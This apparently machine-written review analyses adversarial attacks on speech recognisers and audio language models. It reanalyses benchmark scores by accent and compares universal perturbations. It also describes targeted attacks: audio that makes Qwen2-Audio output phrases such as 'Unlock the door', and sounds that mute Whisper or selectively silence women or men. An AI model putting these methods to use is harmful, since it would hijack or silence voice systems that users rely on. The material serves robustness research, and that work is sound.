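Here X is clean speech and Xₛ is speech in the difficult condition s. For attacks, this is the rise in percentage points used so far. Accented recordings have no unaccented version to compare with, so Shah and colleagues subtract the model's WER on LibriSpeech instead. The accent score therefore includes the effects of all other differences between Common Voice and LibriSpeech's audiobooks, such as cheaper microphones. The recogniser attacked in *ACES*, wav2vec2-base-960h, has a WER of 3.7% on LibriSpeech, but in *ACES* its WER was 14.0% on US speakers from Common Voice. About 10 of the 25.4 points in its accent score may therefore have nothing to do with accent.

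The normalised version divides by an estimate of how badly the condition damages the audio:

NWERD = 100 · WERD / Q

Q comes from two programs that predict how listeners would rate sound quality, rescaled to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. Shah and colleagues divide WERD by Q, so errors on nearly undamaged audio count for more when they average over many conditions. They describe only the division, but their published scores imply that they also multiply by 100. For example, Whisper large has a WERD of 3.7 on accented English, where Q is 33.1, and an NWERD of 11.2. Since Q is the same for every model on accented English, normalising doesn't change the models' ranking. Shah and colleagues use plain WERD for attacks because the perturbation is different for each model, so Q would be too.

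### How the models scored

The table gives WERD for the 16 English models that have separate attack scores for LibriSpeech or TED-LIUM, ordered by their accent score. A dash marks a missing score.

| Model | Accented speech | Per-recording, LibriSpeech | Per-recording, TED-LIUM | Universal, LibriSpeech | Universal, TED-LIUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 3.7 | 43.6 | 63.6 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
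| Whisper medium | 4.1 | 51.9 | 61.3 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Canary | 4.6 | 61.7 | – | 7.7 | 21.9 |
| Whisper small | 6.5 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 8.3 | 2.2 |
| Whisper base | 10.0 | 96.7 | 80.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Whisper tiny, English-only | 12.7 | 90.2 | 90.7 | 9.4 | 51.7 |
| HuBERT XL | 12.9 | 54.4 | 19.1 | 26.7 | 1.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 13.5 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| Whisper tiny | 13.9 | – | 110.9 | 22.5 | 1.3 |
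| wav2vec 2.0 large, "robust" | 13.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 | 45.8 | 1.0 |
| HuBERT large | 14.1 | 50.0 | 13.9 | 34.9 | 0.7 |
| MMS-1B | 18.1 | 44.6 | 53.1 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 20.0 | 44.3 | 17.9 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 25.4 | 53.6 | 19.9 | 29.5 | 7.1 |
| SpeechT5 | 89.7 | 106.4 | 90.6 | 52.4 | 31.8 |
| DeepSpeech | 93.4 | 62.9 | 51.5 | – | 15.3 |

On accented speech, the larger Whisper models and Canary lost about 4 or 5 points, and the Parakeet models lost between 4 and 6. The wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models lost 13 to 25. The models rank in much the same order on speech with noise, echo and other ordinary distortions.

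The ranking seems to reverse under the per-recording attack. Averaged over LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM, WER rose by 31.1 points for wav2vec 2.0 large, 53.6 for Whisper large and about 70 for the larger Parakeet models. Canary has only a LibriSpeech score, a rise of 61.7 points, which is not comparable with these averages. Shah and colleagues conclude that wav2vec models resist this attack best, but nearly all of that lead comes from TED-LIUM. On LibriSpeech, WER rose by 44.3 points for wav2vec 2.0 large and 43.6 for Whisper large, and the "robust" wav2vec model did about as badly as Canary.

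The universal attack did much less damage to most models. Shah and colleagues name MMS-1B, Whisper base and Whisper small as the most robust to it, and say that perturbations generalise less well across recordings on the smaller Whisper models. Their scores support this for Whisper base, which had an average rise of 2.7 points. But Whisper medium (3.7) did better than Whisper small (about 5), and the two tiny models did worse than all three. MMS-1B's average rise of 3.1 points is low, but it transcribes English poorly even without an attack, with a clean WER of 15.4% on LibriSpeech and 30.2% on TED-LIUM.

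### Does a good accent score predict resistance to attack?

Spearman's rank correlation answers this by comparing each model's position in two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Shah and colleagues don't report this correlation, but the following values can be calculated from the table above, each using 15 or 16 models.

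| Accent rank compared with rank under | LibriSpeech | TED-LIUM |
|---|---|---|
| Per-recording attack | 0.08 | −0.31 |
| Universal attack | 0.78 | −0.08 |

With 15 unrelated models, chance would produce correlations between about −0.5 and 0.5 in 95% of cases. These models come from a few families, which makes large correlations by chance more likely. So for the per-recording attack, a model's accent rank is almost no help in predicting its rank under attack. Ranking the models by their WER on accented speech, instead of by its rise over LibriSpeech, doesn't change this (0.17 and 0.00).

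The correlation of 0.78 is too large to dismiss easily as chance. It mostly reflects a difference between model families. Whisper and Canary did well on accents and under the universal attack on LibriSpeech, while the wav2vec and HuBERT models did worse on both. This difference disappears on TED-LIUM. WER for HuBERT large rose by 34.9 points on LibriSpeech and by 0.7 on TED-LIUM, while English-only Whisper tiny went from 9.4 to 51.7.

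A model's attack robustness rank on one dataset doesn't predict its rank on another very well. Across the models with scores on both LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.55 for the per-recording attack and −0.15 for the universal one. If a model's rank under the universal attack changes this much with the recordings, no accent score could predict it reliably.

Pooling the model families hides two opposite patterns within them. The four multilingual Whisper models with LibriSpeech scores rank in exactly the same order on accents and on the per-recording attack, with larger models better at both. Among the six wav2vec and HuBERT models, those that handle accents better tend to resist the attack less well (correlation of −0.6 on LibriSpeech).

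### What is missing: an attack on accented speech

Shah and colleagues attacked audiobooks and TED talks but not the 640 accented recordings, so each model's accent score and attack score come from different speakers. Whisper large lost 3.7 points on accented speech and 43.6 under attack on LibriSpeech, but its loss on accented speech under attack wouldn't necessarily be the sum of the two. It might be smaller if the attack spoils words the model already gets wrong because of the accent, or larger if the attack does extra damage to words the model only just recognises, as seemed to happen in *ACES*.

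The correlations can therefore help someone choose between models, but they can't show whether an attack harms accented speakers more than others. They also can't separate the effect of new accents from that of new speakers. The accented set includes British English, which is not new to models trained on LibriSpeech, and Whisper's training accents are unknown. Shah and colleagues' released scripts can apply the attacks to any speech dataset, so attacking both the accented recordings and US recordings from Common Voice would take little new work.

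### Why the ranking changes between audiobooks and talks

Shah and colleagues note that most wav2vec models are much more robust on TED-LIUM than on LibriSpeech, and say the opposite is true of Whisper and Canary. Their scores for the per-recording attack show this reversal only for Whisper large and medium. The attack harmed Whisper small and base a little more on LibriSpeech, and Canary has no TED-LIUM score to compare.

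*Speech Robust Bench* does not explain the wav2vec results. PGD may have worked badly on those models. In 2022, Olivier and Raj raised the WER of a wav2vec 2.0 base model to 84% on LibriSpeech with 25 dB perturbations computed on a related model. Half of the settings in *Speech Robust Bench*, those at 20 and 10 dB, allow louder perturbations. If wav2vec 2.0 base had reached 84% at those two settings on TED-LIUM, its average rise would have been at least 33 points, even if the quieter settings had no effect, rather than the reported 19.9. Talks might be harder to attack than audiobooks, but the results for the larger Whisper models do not suggest this. A better-tuned attack might remove much of wav2vec's apparent advantage.

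### Spanish speakers, and men and women

Four multilingual models have scores for attacks on both English and Spanish audiobooks. The per-recording attack did more harm in Spanish every time:

| Model | Clean WER, English | Clean WER, Spanish | Rise, English | Rise, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1.7% | 3.2% | 61.7 | 84.3 |
| Whisper large | 3.9% | 5.8% | 43.6 | 65.0 |
| Whisper base | 5.9% | 14.8% | 96.7 | 159.5 |
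| MMS-1B | 15.4% | 15.7% | 44.6 | 53.8 |

MMS-1B transcribed both languages equally well without an attack but lost 9 more points in Spanish under attack, so clean accuracy can't account for the whole difference.

Shah and colleagues say that wav2vec models are generally more robust than Whisper and Canary in Spanish too. This is true of the smaller Spanish wav2vec model, whose WER rose by 33.8 points from a clean 25.7%, but the larger one did worse than Whisper large under both attacks. Across the seven Spanish models, accent rank correlates with attack rank at 0.64 for the per-recording attack and 0.57 for the universal attack. Both correlations are higher than most of the English ones, but with only seven models, neither is clearly distinguishable from chance. Canary's WER rose by 205 points on accented Spanish even without an attack, which means it output many words that nobody had said.

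Languages that are scarce in Whisper's training data offer another way to study poorly represented speakers. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked Whisper's language identification, using 100 Common Voice sentences in each of seven languages. At 45 dB, the attack made Whisper medium misidentify the language and transcribe the speech as if it were in the wrong one. WER went above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are scarce in the training data, and to 75% or more for some better-represented languages. For the best-represented ones, such as Italian, it rose by 16 to 60 points. Scarce languages also tend to have more errors before an attack, so the attacked WER overstates the difference in vulnerability. The method doesn't carry over directly to accents, since Whisper has no accent detector to attack.

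For men and women, Shah and colleagues use the logarithm of a ratio:

LWERR = log₂( WER for women / WER for men )

A value of 0 means that women and men have equal WERs, and 1 means that women's WER is double men's. Women had the higher WER on average in LibriSpeech and the Spanish audiobooks, while men did in TED-LIUM, Common Voice and a collection of recorded meetings. Under attack, Whisper large's WER on LibriSpeech rose considerably more for women than for men. The attack, PGD, follows the model's gradient for each recording, so there is no reason to expect it to harm everyone equally, though Shah and colleagues find the difference surprising because the attack doesn't target any particular range of frequencies. The LibriSpeech test set has only 20 women and 20 men, and TED-LIUM has 6 women and 10 men, so a few speakers may account for the reversals between collections.

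### Size, training data and design

Model size is the best-supported explanation. The Whisper models share a design and most of their training data, and harm from the per-recording attack on LibriSpeech falls steadily from 96.7 points for the base model to 43.6 for the large one. Olivier and Raj found the same pattern in 2022 with 75 LibriSpeech recordings. They compared Whisper with a SpeechBrain Transformer encoder-decoder trained only on LibriSpeech. White noise at 0 dB is as strong as the speech.

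| Model | Parameters | WER, clean | WER, white noise at 0 dB | WER, PGD at 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

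Whisper small and the SpeechBrain model are close in size and in clean accuracy. Whisper small did far better in white noise but was no more resistant to attacks, even though it was trained on hundreds of times more audio. For each of the five multilingual Whisper models, an adversarial perturbation with a hundredth of the white noise's amplitude caused more errors than the noise did. Olivier and Raj concluded that Whisper's resistance to random noise doesn't extend to adversarial attacks.

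Larger models are not always more robust to attack, though. HuBERT XL has three times as many parameters as HuBERT large but did worse under the per-recording attack on both English collections.

More training data helps with accents but apparently not with attacks. Shah and colleagues tested three versions of wav2vec 2.0 large, all with 317 million parameters. The version trained on 960 hours of audio lost 20.0 points on accented speech and 44.3 under the per-recording attack on LibriSpeech. The self-trained version, which also learned from its own transcripts of unlabelled audio, used 60,000 hours and lost 13.5 points on accented speech and 58.0 under attack. The "robust" version used 63,000 hours and lost 13.9 and 61.0. These results are weak evidence that extra data makes attacks worse, because the training methods also differ and the differences under attack are small on TED-LIUM. They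 are better evidence that a model can improve on accents without becoming any harder to attack.

Shah and colleagues found that CTC models were the most robust to attack, whereas Olivier and Raj had earlier found encoder-decoders more robust. Olivier and Raj's comparison is better controlled because they tested each encoder-decoder against a CTC model made from its own encoder. Most of the CTC models that Shah and colleagues attacked belong to the wav2vec and HuBERT families, whose advantage depends on TED-LIUM. Parakeet's CTC and transducer versions are a fairer comparison because they have the same number of parameters and hours of training audio. The per-recording attack raised WER by 71.2 points for one and 69.1 for the other, so CTC by itself seems to offer no protection.

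Wav2vec and HuBERT models also share pretraining on unlabelled audio, which can help an attacker. In their earlier study, Olivier and Raj attacked the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 base network before it was fine-tuned for transcription. They searched for the perturbation δ that maximised ‖c(x + δ) − c(x)‖², where c is the network's internal representation of the audio, so they needed no transcript. At 20 dB, these perturbations raised the WER of a recogniser fine-tuned from that network from 3.5% to 96.4%, while wav2vec 2.0 large, which has a different pretrained network, reached only 10.0%.

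### Newer tests

Work from 2026 has again examined how model design affects robustness, mostly by computing attacks on one model and using them on another. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) reports testing Whisper on four kinds of perturbation computed on wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT. Whisper's WER stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its clean level of roughly 4%, which the paper attributes to Whisper's architecture. This robustness does not extend to attacks computed on Whisper itself, which work very well.

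The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) changes the features that describe the speech, then uses a network called a vocoder to turn them back into sound. Audio made this way to fool Whisper small also caused more errors than competing attacks did on Whisper tiny, Whisper large and CTC versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, so a difference in model design evidently doesn't stop every attack.

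*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) extends attack testing to recent recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR, VibeVoice-ASR, FireRed-ASR and OpenAI's commercial GPT-4o-mini-transcribe, using 200 English and 200 Chinese utterances. Researchers would need to test the same recognisers on accented speech, ideally with and without the attack, to find out whether accent scores predict attack robustness any better for these models than for earlier ones.

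## Perturbations fitted on some speakers and tested on others

A universal perturbation can be applied to a speaker whose voice was not used to fit it, whether or not the recogniser was trained on that voice. Shah and colleagues' universal attack harmed most recognisers less than PGD did, and its strength varied widely between datasets.

### One signal for every voice

When PGD runs on a single recording, it can exploit anything peculiar to that recording, such as a weak consonant. A universal perturbation must be ready before the victim speaks, so it has to rely on weaknesses that many voices share. If the attacker has collected N recordings x₁ to x_N, he looks for the δ that minimises the average

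(1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the attacker's loss for one recording. In an untargeted attack it is the recogniser's usual loss with the sign reversed, and in a targeted attack it is the loss for the phrase the attacker wants. The average approximates the expected loss over all the speech the attacker might encounter, which he can't compute. If the collection contains only a few speakers, δ may depend on their pitch or vowels and fail on other speakers.

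Averaging the loss over recordings also gives more weight to accents with more recordings. If 5 recordings in 100 have an Indian accent, a perturbation that fails on all five can still have a very low average loss. A universal attack might therefore fail on speakers with a rare accent while working on everybody else. In that case, having a rare accent would protect them, although it usually makes speech recognition less accurate for them.

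Nafez and colleagues, who attack fine-tuned recognisers one recording at a time, describe universal attacks as giving up some effect on each recording in order to be reusable. *Hearing the Unspoken* compares attacks on wav2vec 2.0 large, using perturbations at 20 dB SNR that cover three seconds of each recording. The universal perturbation, fitted on one set of LibriSpeech readers and tested on another, raised WER from 2% to an average of 13.8%. White noise at the same level had almost no effect. PGD, computed separately for each recording, reached only 14.2%, so making the perturbation universal seems to have weakened it very little. But the paper's own attack reached 27.9% without access to the speech it was about to disrupt, so this version of PGD was probably far from the strongest possible.

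### Early universal attacks

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, fitted the first universal perturbations for speech recognition, using 5,000 Common Voice recordings and Mozilla's DeepSpeech. Their program goes through the recordings one at a time. If the current perturbation fails on a recording, the program adds a small change that makes the attack succeed on it, then trims the result to the size limit. The attack succeeds if it changes more than half the characters in DeepSpeech's transcript of the unaltered recording. Errors that DeepSpeech already makes on a speaker therefore don't count towards success.

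| Perturbation's peak relative to speech | Success on fitting recordings | Success on new recordings | Success on new recordings, WaveNet recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| −42 dB | 57.5% | 56.1% | – |
| −38 dB | 72.8% | 72.5% | 27.0% |
| −36 dB | 83.3% | 80.5% | 31.2% |
| −32 dB | 89.5% | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| −30 dB | 90.6% | 88.2% | 63.3% |

On DeepSpeech, the attack lost less than 3 points when applied to new recordings. Neekhara and colleagues don't say whether the two sets of recordings share speakers, so the loss on new speakers could be somewhat larger.

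They also tried random noise with the same peak, which succeeded much less often. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022) shows why this check matters. It fitted a universal attack on a program that recognises single spoken commands, then used it against DeepSpeech at 5 dB SNR. The attack raised the share of wrong characters from 23.7% to 51.5%, but plain Gaussian noise raised it nearly as much, to 47.4%. A simpler version of the attack reached 73.5%.

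In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) attacked all speakers with a single 0.64-second sound, played before the speech instead of on top of it. The sound makes Whisper immediately produce the special marker that ends each transcript, so it transcribes nothing. They fitted the sound on one part of LibriSpeech and tested it on another with different speakers. Whisper transcribed nothing for between 97.8% and 99.7% of recordings, depending on the Whisper model, while a random sound of the same length never had this effect. The recordings that Whisper still transcribed were much longer than the rest, with averages of 31 to 79 words against about 18, so the length of the speech seems to have mattered more than the voice.

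### Three phrases and three collections of new speakers

In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) tried the harder task of making a model output a chosen phrase regardless of who is speaking. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, which accepts both speech and text. It processes audio with the encoder from Whisper large-v3 and passes the result to a language model, which writes the response. Their attacker can compute gradients only for the encoder.

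They first synthesised a recording of the phrase and ran it through the encoder, which gave a sequence of T frames, H₁ to H_T. They then fitted δ on LibriSpeech's train-clean-100 set so that the encoder's frames for any recording would point in the same directions as these:

ℓ(x + δ) = (1/T) · Σₜ ( 1 − cos( E(x + δ)ₜ , Hₜ ) )

Here E(x + δ)ₜ is the encoder's output at frame t for the attacked recording, and the cosine is 1 when two outputs point in the same direction. To reach a low loss, δ must override both the speaker's words and voice.

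Ziv and colleagues fitted a separate perturbation for each of three phrases, with ε at 0.02 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. They tested each on 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the phrase exactly, ignoring capitals and punctuation. For "Hey Qwen", they also accepted spellings such as "Quinn".

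| Phrase | LibriSpeech test-other | MInDS-14 | Speech Commands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey Qwen | 79.4% | 78.1% | 61.0% | 72.8% |
| Unlock the door | 94.5% | 97.7% | 85.5% | 92.6% |
| I will delete your data | 89.0% | 92.0% | 93.6% | 91.5% |
| Random noise | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

LibriSpeech test-other is the clearest test of new speakers because it also consists of audiobook recordings, but none of its readers appear in train-clean-100. Success rates there were between 79% and 95%, so the perturbations evidently don't depend on the voices used to fit them. Ziv and colleagues don't give a success rate for the fitting speakers, so we can't tell how much less effective the perturbations were on new ones.

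The random-noise control is less informative here than in an untargeted attack. Noise may spoil many words, but it will hardly ever produce "Unlock the door", so the 0% result was expected. The control does rule out chance as the source of the phrases.

### What else changed with the speakers

Ziv and colleagues used US, British and Australian English recordings from MInDS-14, a collection of spoken requests. Success was within about 3 points of the LibriSpeech figure for every phrase, and higher for two of them. These results don't isolate the effect of accent, because MInDS-14 also has telephone-style sampling, which removes the higher frequencies from the speech. The two changes could have opposite effects and cancel out. Ziv and colleagues presumably added the perturbation after converting the recordings to the format Whisper's encoder needs, in which case there was no speech at the higher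 frequencies to mask the perturbation. On a real call, the line would remove those frequencies from the perturbation too.

They report no success rate for any single accent, but if each accent supplied a third of the 1,000 recordings, the pooled figures imply a minimum for each. "Unlock the door" failed on only 23 recordings, so even if all 23 were in the same accent, the attack would have succeeded on 93% of that accent's recordings. The same calculation gives a minimum of 76% for "I will delete your data" and 34% for "Hey Qwen", so "Hey Qwen" could have worked badly on one accent without the pooled result showing it.

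The accents also make the test easy. US English is the most common accent in LibriSpeech, and some of its readers are British, so only Australian English might be nearly new to the attack. The experiment includes none of the accents with the most errors in *ACES*, such as Indian and Malaysian English.

Each Speech Commands recording is one second long and contains a single keyword. "Hey Qwen" lost 18 points compared with LibriSpeech and "Unlock the door" lost 9, but "I will delete your data", the longest phrase, gained nearly 5. Ziv and colleagues suggest that "Hey Qwen" did worse because of the short duration and the particular sounds in the keywords. A short recording gives the perturbation less time to act, but it also contains less speech to override. The speakers, microphones and vocabulary also changed, so the differences can't be attributed to length alone.

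Loudness may also vary between the collections. Ziv and colleagues limit the perturbation's amplitude rather than its SNR, so the attack is stronger relative to the speech in quiet recordings, as in *ACES*. They don't report an SNR, and they call the perturbation nearly imperceptible based on a spectrogram. If speech has an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.06, a perturbation that stayed at the amplitude limit throughout would be only about 10 dB quieter than the speech.

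*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extended the muting attack to Qwen2-Audio with a 3.2-second sound, again fitted on LibriSpeech. One test set was the Artie Bias Corpus, 1,712 recordings by 969 Common Voice volunteers, compiled to detect demographic bias. The attack silenced 99.2% of these recordings, all but about 14, so it cannot have failed on any sizeable accent group, though it could have failed on an accent with only a few recordings. It was less reliable in other languages, silencing 92.0% of French recordings and 74.0% of German ones. These tests put no limit on the sound's amplitude, but limiting it to 0.02 reduced success on LibriSpeech only from 99.9% to 98.3%.

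### Changing the fitting speakers

The easiest way to isolate the effect of an unseen speaker is to keep the test recordings the same and change the speakers used for fitting. *Hearing the Unspoken* comes closest to this, although its main attack isn't strictly universal. The attacker trains a network that takes the first few seconds of speech, predicts the next words with a language model, and produces a perturbation for the following three seconds. Like a universal perturbation, the network has to work on new speakers.

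*Hearing the Unspoken* compares two attack networks, one trained on LibriSpeech and the other on Common Voice, which has more varied speakers and accents. Each attacks recordings from both collections. On LibriSpeech, after two or three seconds of input audio, the shares of recordings the two networks damaged were within 1 percentage point of each other at both a moderate and a severe threshold. On Common Voice, they performed almost identically after one to three seconds, but after four seconds the LibriSpeech network did better than the one trained on Common Voice.

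This is better evidence that an attack need not be fitted on similar voices than Ziv and colleagues' results are, because each comparison uses the same test recordings. It doesn't show that the attack harms every accent equally. The recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, had a clean WER of 26% on Common Voice and 2% on LibriSpeech, and there are no separate results for particular accents.

### New recognisers are harder than new speakers

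A perturbation that works on new speakers may still fail on a new recogniser. Neekhara and colleagues' perturbations lost less than 3 points on new recordings, but between 25 and 49 points when tried on a recogniser based on WaveNet instead of DeepSpeech. In the muting attack, the sounds for the various Whisper models silenced at least 92% of recordings in every English collection, but a sound fitted on Whisper tiny or medium silenced none when Raina and colleagues tried it on other sizes.

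Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end marker having no pronunciation. Different models must learn roughly the same sounds for an ordinary word because it has a pronunciation, but each model responds to a different artificial sound as the end marker. When they fitted one sound on three English-only models together, their best attempt silenced two of the models and had no effect on the third.

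Other attackers try to improve transfer by fitting the perturbation to make the recogniser output a chosen phrase, then counting any badly wrong transcript as a success. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) uses this method to protect private speech from four commercial recognisers. It tests ten common commands as the phrase because the choice affects how strong the protection is. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the method in *DUAP* to attack speech recognition and speaker recognition at the same time. They fitted a perturbation with Whisper small on 500 LibriSpeech recordings and tested it on 150 recordings from a set with different readers. They counted the attack as a success when the recogniser got at least half the characters wrong.

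| Recogniser | DUAP (−7.0 dB SNR) | AdvDDoS (−10.2 dB SNR) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small (used for fitting) | 100% | 92.0% |
| DeepSpeech2 | 100% | 100% |
| Tencent | 84.0% | 18.0% |
| Alibaba | 84.2% | 54.4% |
| iFlytek | 60.0% | 37.3% |

The weakness of this result is how loud the perturbation is. At −7 dB, it has more than twice the amplitude of the speech. A program that predicts listeners' ratings of sound quality gave the attacked recordings 1.6 out of 5, so Sun and colleagues' description of the perturbation as imperceptible is hard to accept. They also report no test with random noise, which can cause many errors on its own. In Olivier and Raj's experiment, white noise only as loud as the speech gave Whisper small a WER of 52%.

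Loudness alone can't explain DUAP's results, because AdvDDoS, an earlier universal attack, did much worse on all three commercial recognisers with a perturbation about 3 dB louder. The shape of DUAP's signal evidently matters too, but how much more effective it is than ordinary noise at −7 dB remains unknown. Sun and colleagues give no results by speaker or accent.

### Attacks that act on one group of speakers

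Ma and colleagues deliberately produced unequal harm to different speakers, which would be a side effect in the attacks above. They changed the objective so that the sound played before the speech would silence Qwen2-Audio if the speaker is a woman and leave the transcript unchanged if the speaker is a man, or the reverse. The attacker needs to know each speaker's gender only while fitting the sound. They again fitted the sound on one part of LibriSpeech and tested it on readers from another.

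| Attack | Men's WER | Women's WER | Rise for men | Rise for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 4.5% | – | – |
| Silence women | 19.4% | 89.2% | 13.5 | 84.7 |
| Silence men | 73.2% | 6.6% | 67.3 | 2.1 |

The first sound silenced 92.2% of women's recordings and 14.7% of men's. The second silenced 71.2% of men's recordings and barely affected women's. With the amplitude limited to 0.02, the sounds still silenced 85.4% of women's recordings and 68.4% of men's.

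The mistakes seem to depend on which gender the model assigns to the voice. When Ma and colleagues prompted Qwen2-Audio directly for the speaker's gender, it was correct 92.7% of the time. Under the attack on women, its transcripts tended to be longer when it assigned a higher probability to the speaker being male. A man whose voice the model classifies as female is therefore at greater risk of being silenced.

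An attacker might also be able to silence some accents and spare others, since the probes in *ACES* suggest that recognisers represent accents internally too. No study seems to have tried this, and success with gender doesn't guarantee success with accents. Ma and colleagues also made sounds that silence one language and spare another, but their success depended much more on loudness. A sound meant to silence English and spare Chinese worked on 85.4% of English recordings with no amplitude limit, but on only 18.1% with the limit of 0.02.

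## Defended speech-command models tested on known and unknown users

A defence that protects most speakers may protect others much less. In *Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses*, Richards, Raff and Matuszek (2023) trained dozens of networks with various defences and compared the results by accent, age and gender. They describe their study as the first to examine whether the trade-off between accuracy and security in speech affects groups unequally.

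The study tests networks that recognise single spoken words, so it measures accuracy (the share of recordings the network identifies correctly) instead of WER. Most of the networks are versions of M5, a small convolutional network that works directly on the waveform and is far simpler than wav2vec 2.0 or Whisper. The study's question and measures are now more important than its scores.

### Two collections of single words

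To represent known users, Richards and colleagues used AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits, with the same people speaking in the training and test recordings. For unknown users, they used Common Voice Clips, the single-word recordings in Common Voice, with 15,115 recordings for training and 7,640 from other people for testing. The words are the ten digits and a few others, such as "hey" and "yes".

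Neither collection tests an unseen accent. The Common Voice test uses new speakers, but all their accents appear in training. About 47% of the recordings have US accents, 17% have accents from England and 12% have Indian accents. Fourteen of the 49 combinations of gender, age and accent in the test set never occur in training, so a network may be tested on, for example, an older woman from a country represented in training only by young men.

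The main defence was adversarial training, which later researchers have also applied to full recognisers. Richards and colleagues used PGD to attack recordings during training and gave the attacked and clean versions equal weight in the loss. They tried four limits on perturbation size, several levels of random noise, and a variant of M5 designed to make adversarial training work better. The final paper lists 40 networks for Common Voice Clips and 32 for AudioMNIST.

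### Measuring protection for each group

A defence may help a group against weak attacks and fail it against strong ones, so a comparison at a single attack strength can mislead. Richards and colleagues therefore add up a group's accuracy over a whole range of strengths:

AUC_acc(s) = ∫ accuracy of group s at attack strength ε dε, from ε_min to ε_max

This is the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength, and dividing it by the width of the range gives the average accuracy. Their second measure is the largest difference between any two groups sᵢ and sⱼ:

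DP = max [ AUC_acc(sᵢ) − AUC_acc(sⱼ) ]

They call it "defense parity", which is confusing because a larger value means less equality.

Some defences refuse to answer when a recording looks suspicious. For these, Richards and colleagues count how often the system refuses genuine, unattacked recordings, and add this up over all settings of the threshold α that controls how readily it refuses:

AUC_FPR(s) = ∫ share of group s's clean recordings refused at threshold α dα

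FPRP = max [ AUC_FPR(sᵢ) − AUC_FPR(sⱼ) ]

FPR stands for false-positive rate, a false positive being a genuine recording that the system takes for an attack.

As an invented example of how the accuracy measures behave, suppose the speakers have two accents, A and B, and the attack strengths range from 0 to 0.3.

| Accent and network | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | AUC_acc | Average accuracy |
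|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, undefended | 90% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0.075 | 25% |
| B, undefended | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.050 | 17% |
| A, defended | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0.150 | 50% |
| B, defended | 70% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.100 | 33% |

The defence doubles average accuracy for both accents, but it also doubles DP, from 0.025 to 0.050. On this measure it makes the accents less equal, although it protects speakers of accent B much better. Groups hardly differ when a network fails almost completely, so almost any defence that works will tend to widen the differences between them.

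### Known users, unknown users and broken networks

On AudioMNIST, with known users, adversarial training was associated with smaller differences between accents and between age groups. On Common Voice Clips, with unknown users, the association was weaker or reversed. An early version of the paper, which covers only Common Voice Clips, reports that adversarial training was associated with larger differences between accents and between genders, but hardly at all with differences between ages. Raising the size limit in training was associated with larger differences in all three. Richards and colleagues suggest that adversarial training benefits every group only if the groups' speech does not shift between training and use.

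That is plausible, but the scores of the individual networks suggest a simpler explanation. The table below shows their average scores, grouped by the size limit used in adversarial training. The published areas appear to cover a range of attack strengths 0.3 wide, so the "attacked" columns show those areas divided by 0.3, which gives average accuracy.

| Limit in adversarial training | Common Voice Clips, clean | Common Voice Clips, attacked | AudioMNIST, clean | AudioMNIST, attacked |
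|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 82.1% | 0.6% | 97.8% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 79.9% | 2.3% | 93.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.005 | 76.8% | 7.5% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.01 | 74.0% | 9.2% | 11.9% | 6.8% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 4.6% | 9.8% | 5.3% |

On AudioMNIST, adversarial training with any limit above 0.001 severely reduced the networks' accuracy. Only three of the 24 adversarially trained networks got more than 30% of clean recordings right. Twelve of the 24 scored exactly 10%, with or without an attack, which is what a network would score if it gave the same digit for every recording. No attack can change such a network's answer, because the answer doesn't depend on the recording. Its accuracy is also almost the same for every group, since each group says that digit about a tenth of the time.

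If the correlations for AudioMNIST include these networks, the differences between accents and ages may be smaller only because the networks had stopped working for everyone. A network that always gives the same digit has an AUC_acc of 0.030, which is higher, and therefore better, than the score of any AudioMNIST network that could still recognise digits.

Adversarial training did work on Common Voice Clips, up to a limit of 0.01. Average accuracy under attack rose from 0.6% to 9.2%, while clean accuracy fell by about 8 points. As in the invented example, accuracy could differ more between groups once the networks got some words right under attack. Both results could therefore be due entirely to how well adversarial training worked overall, not to whether the speakers were known.

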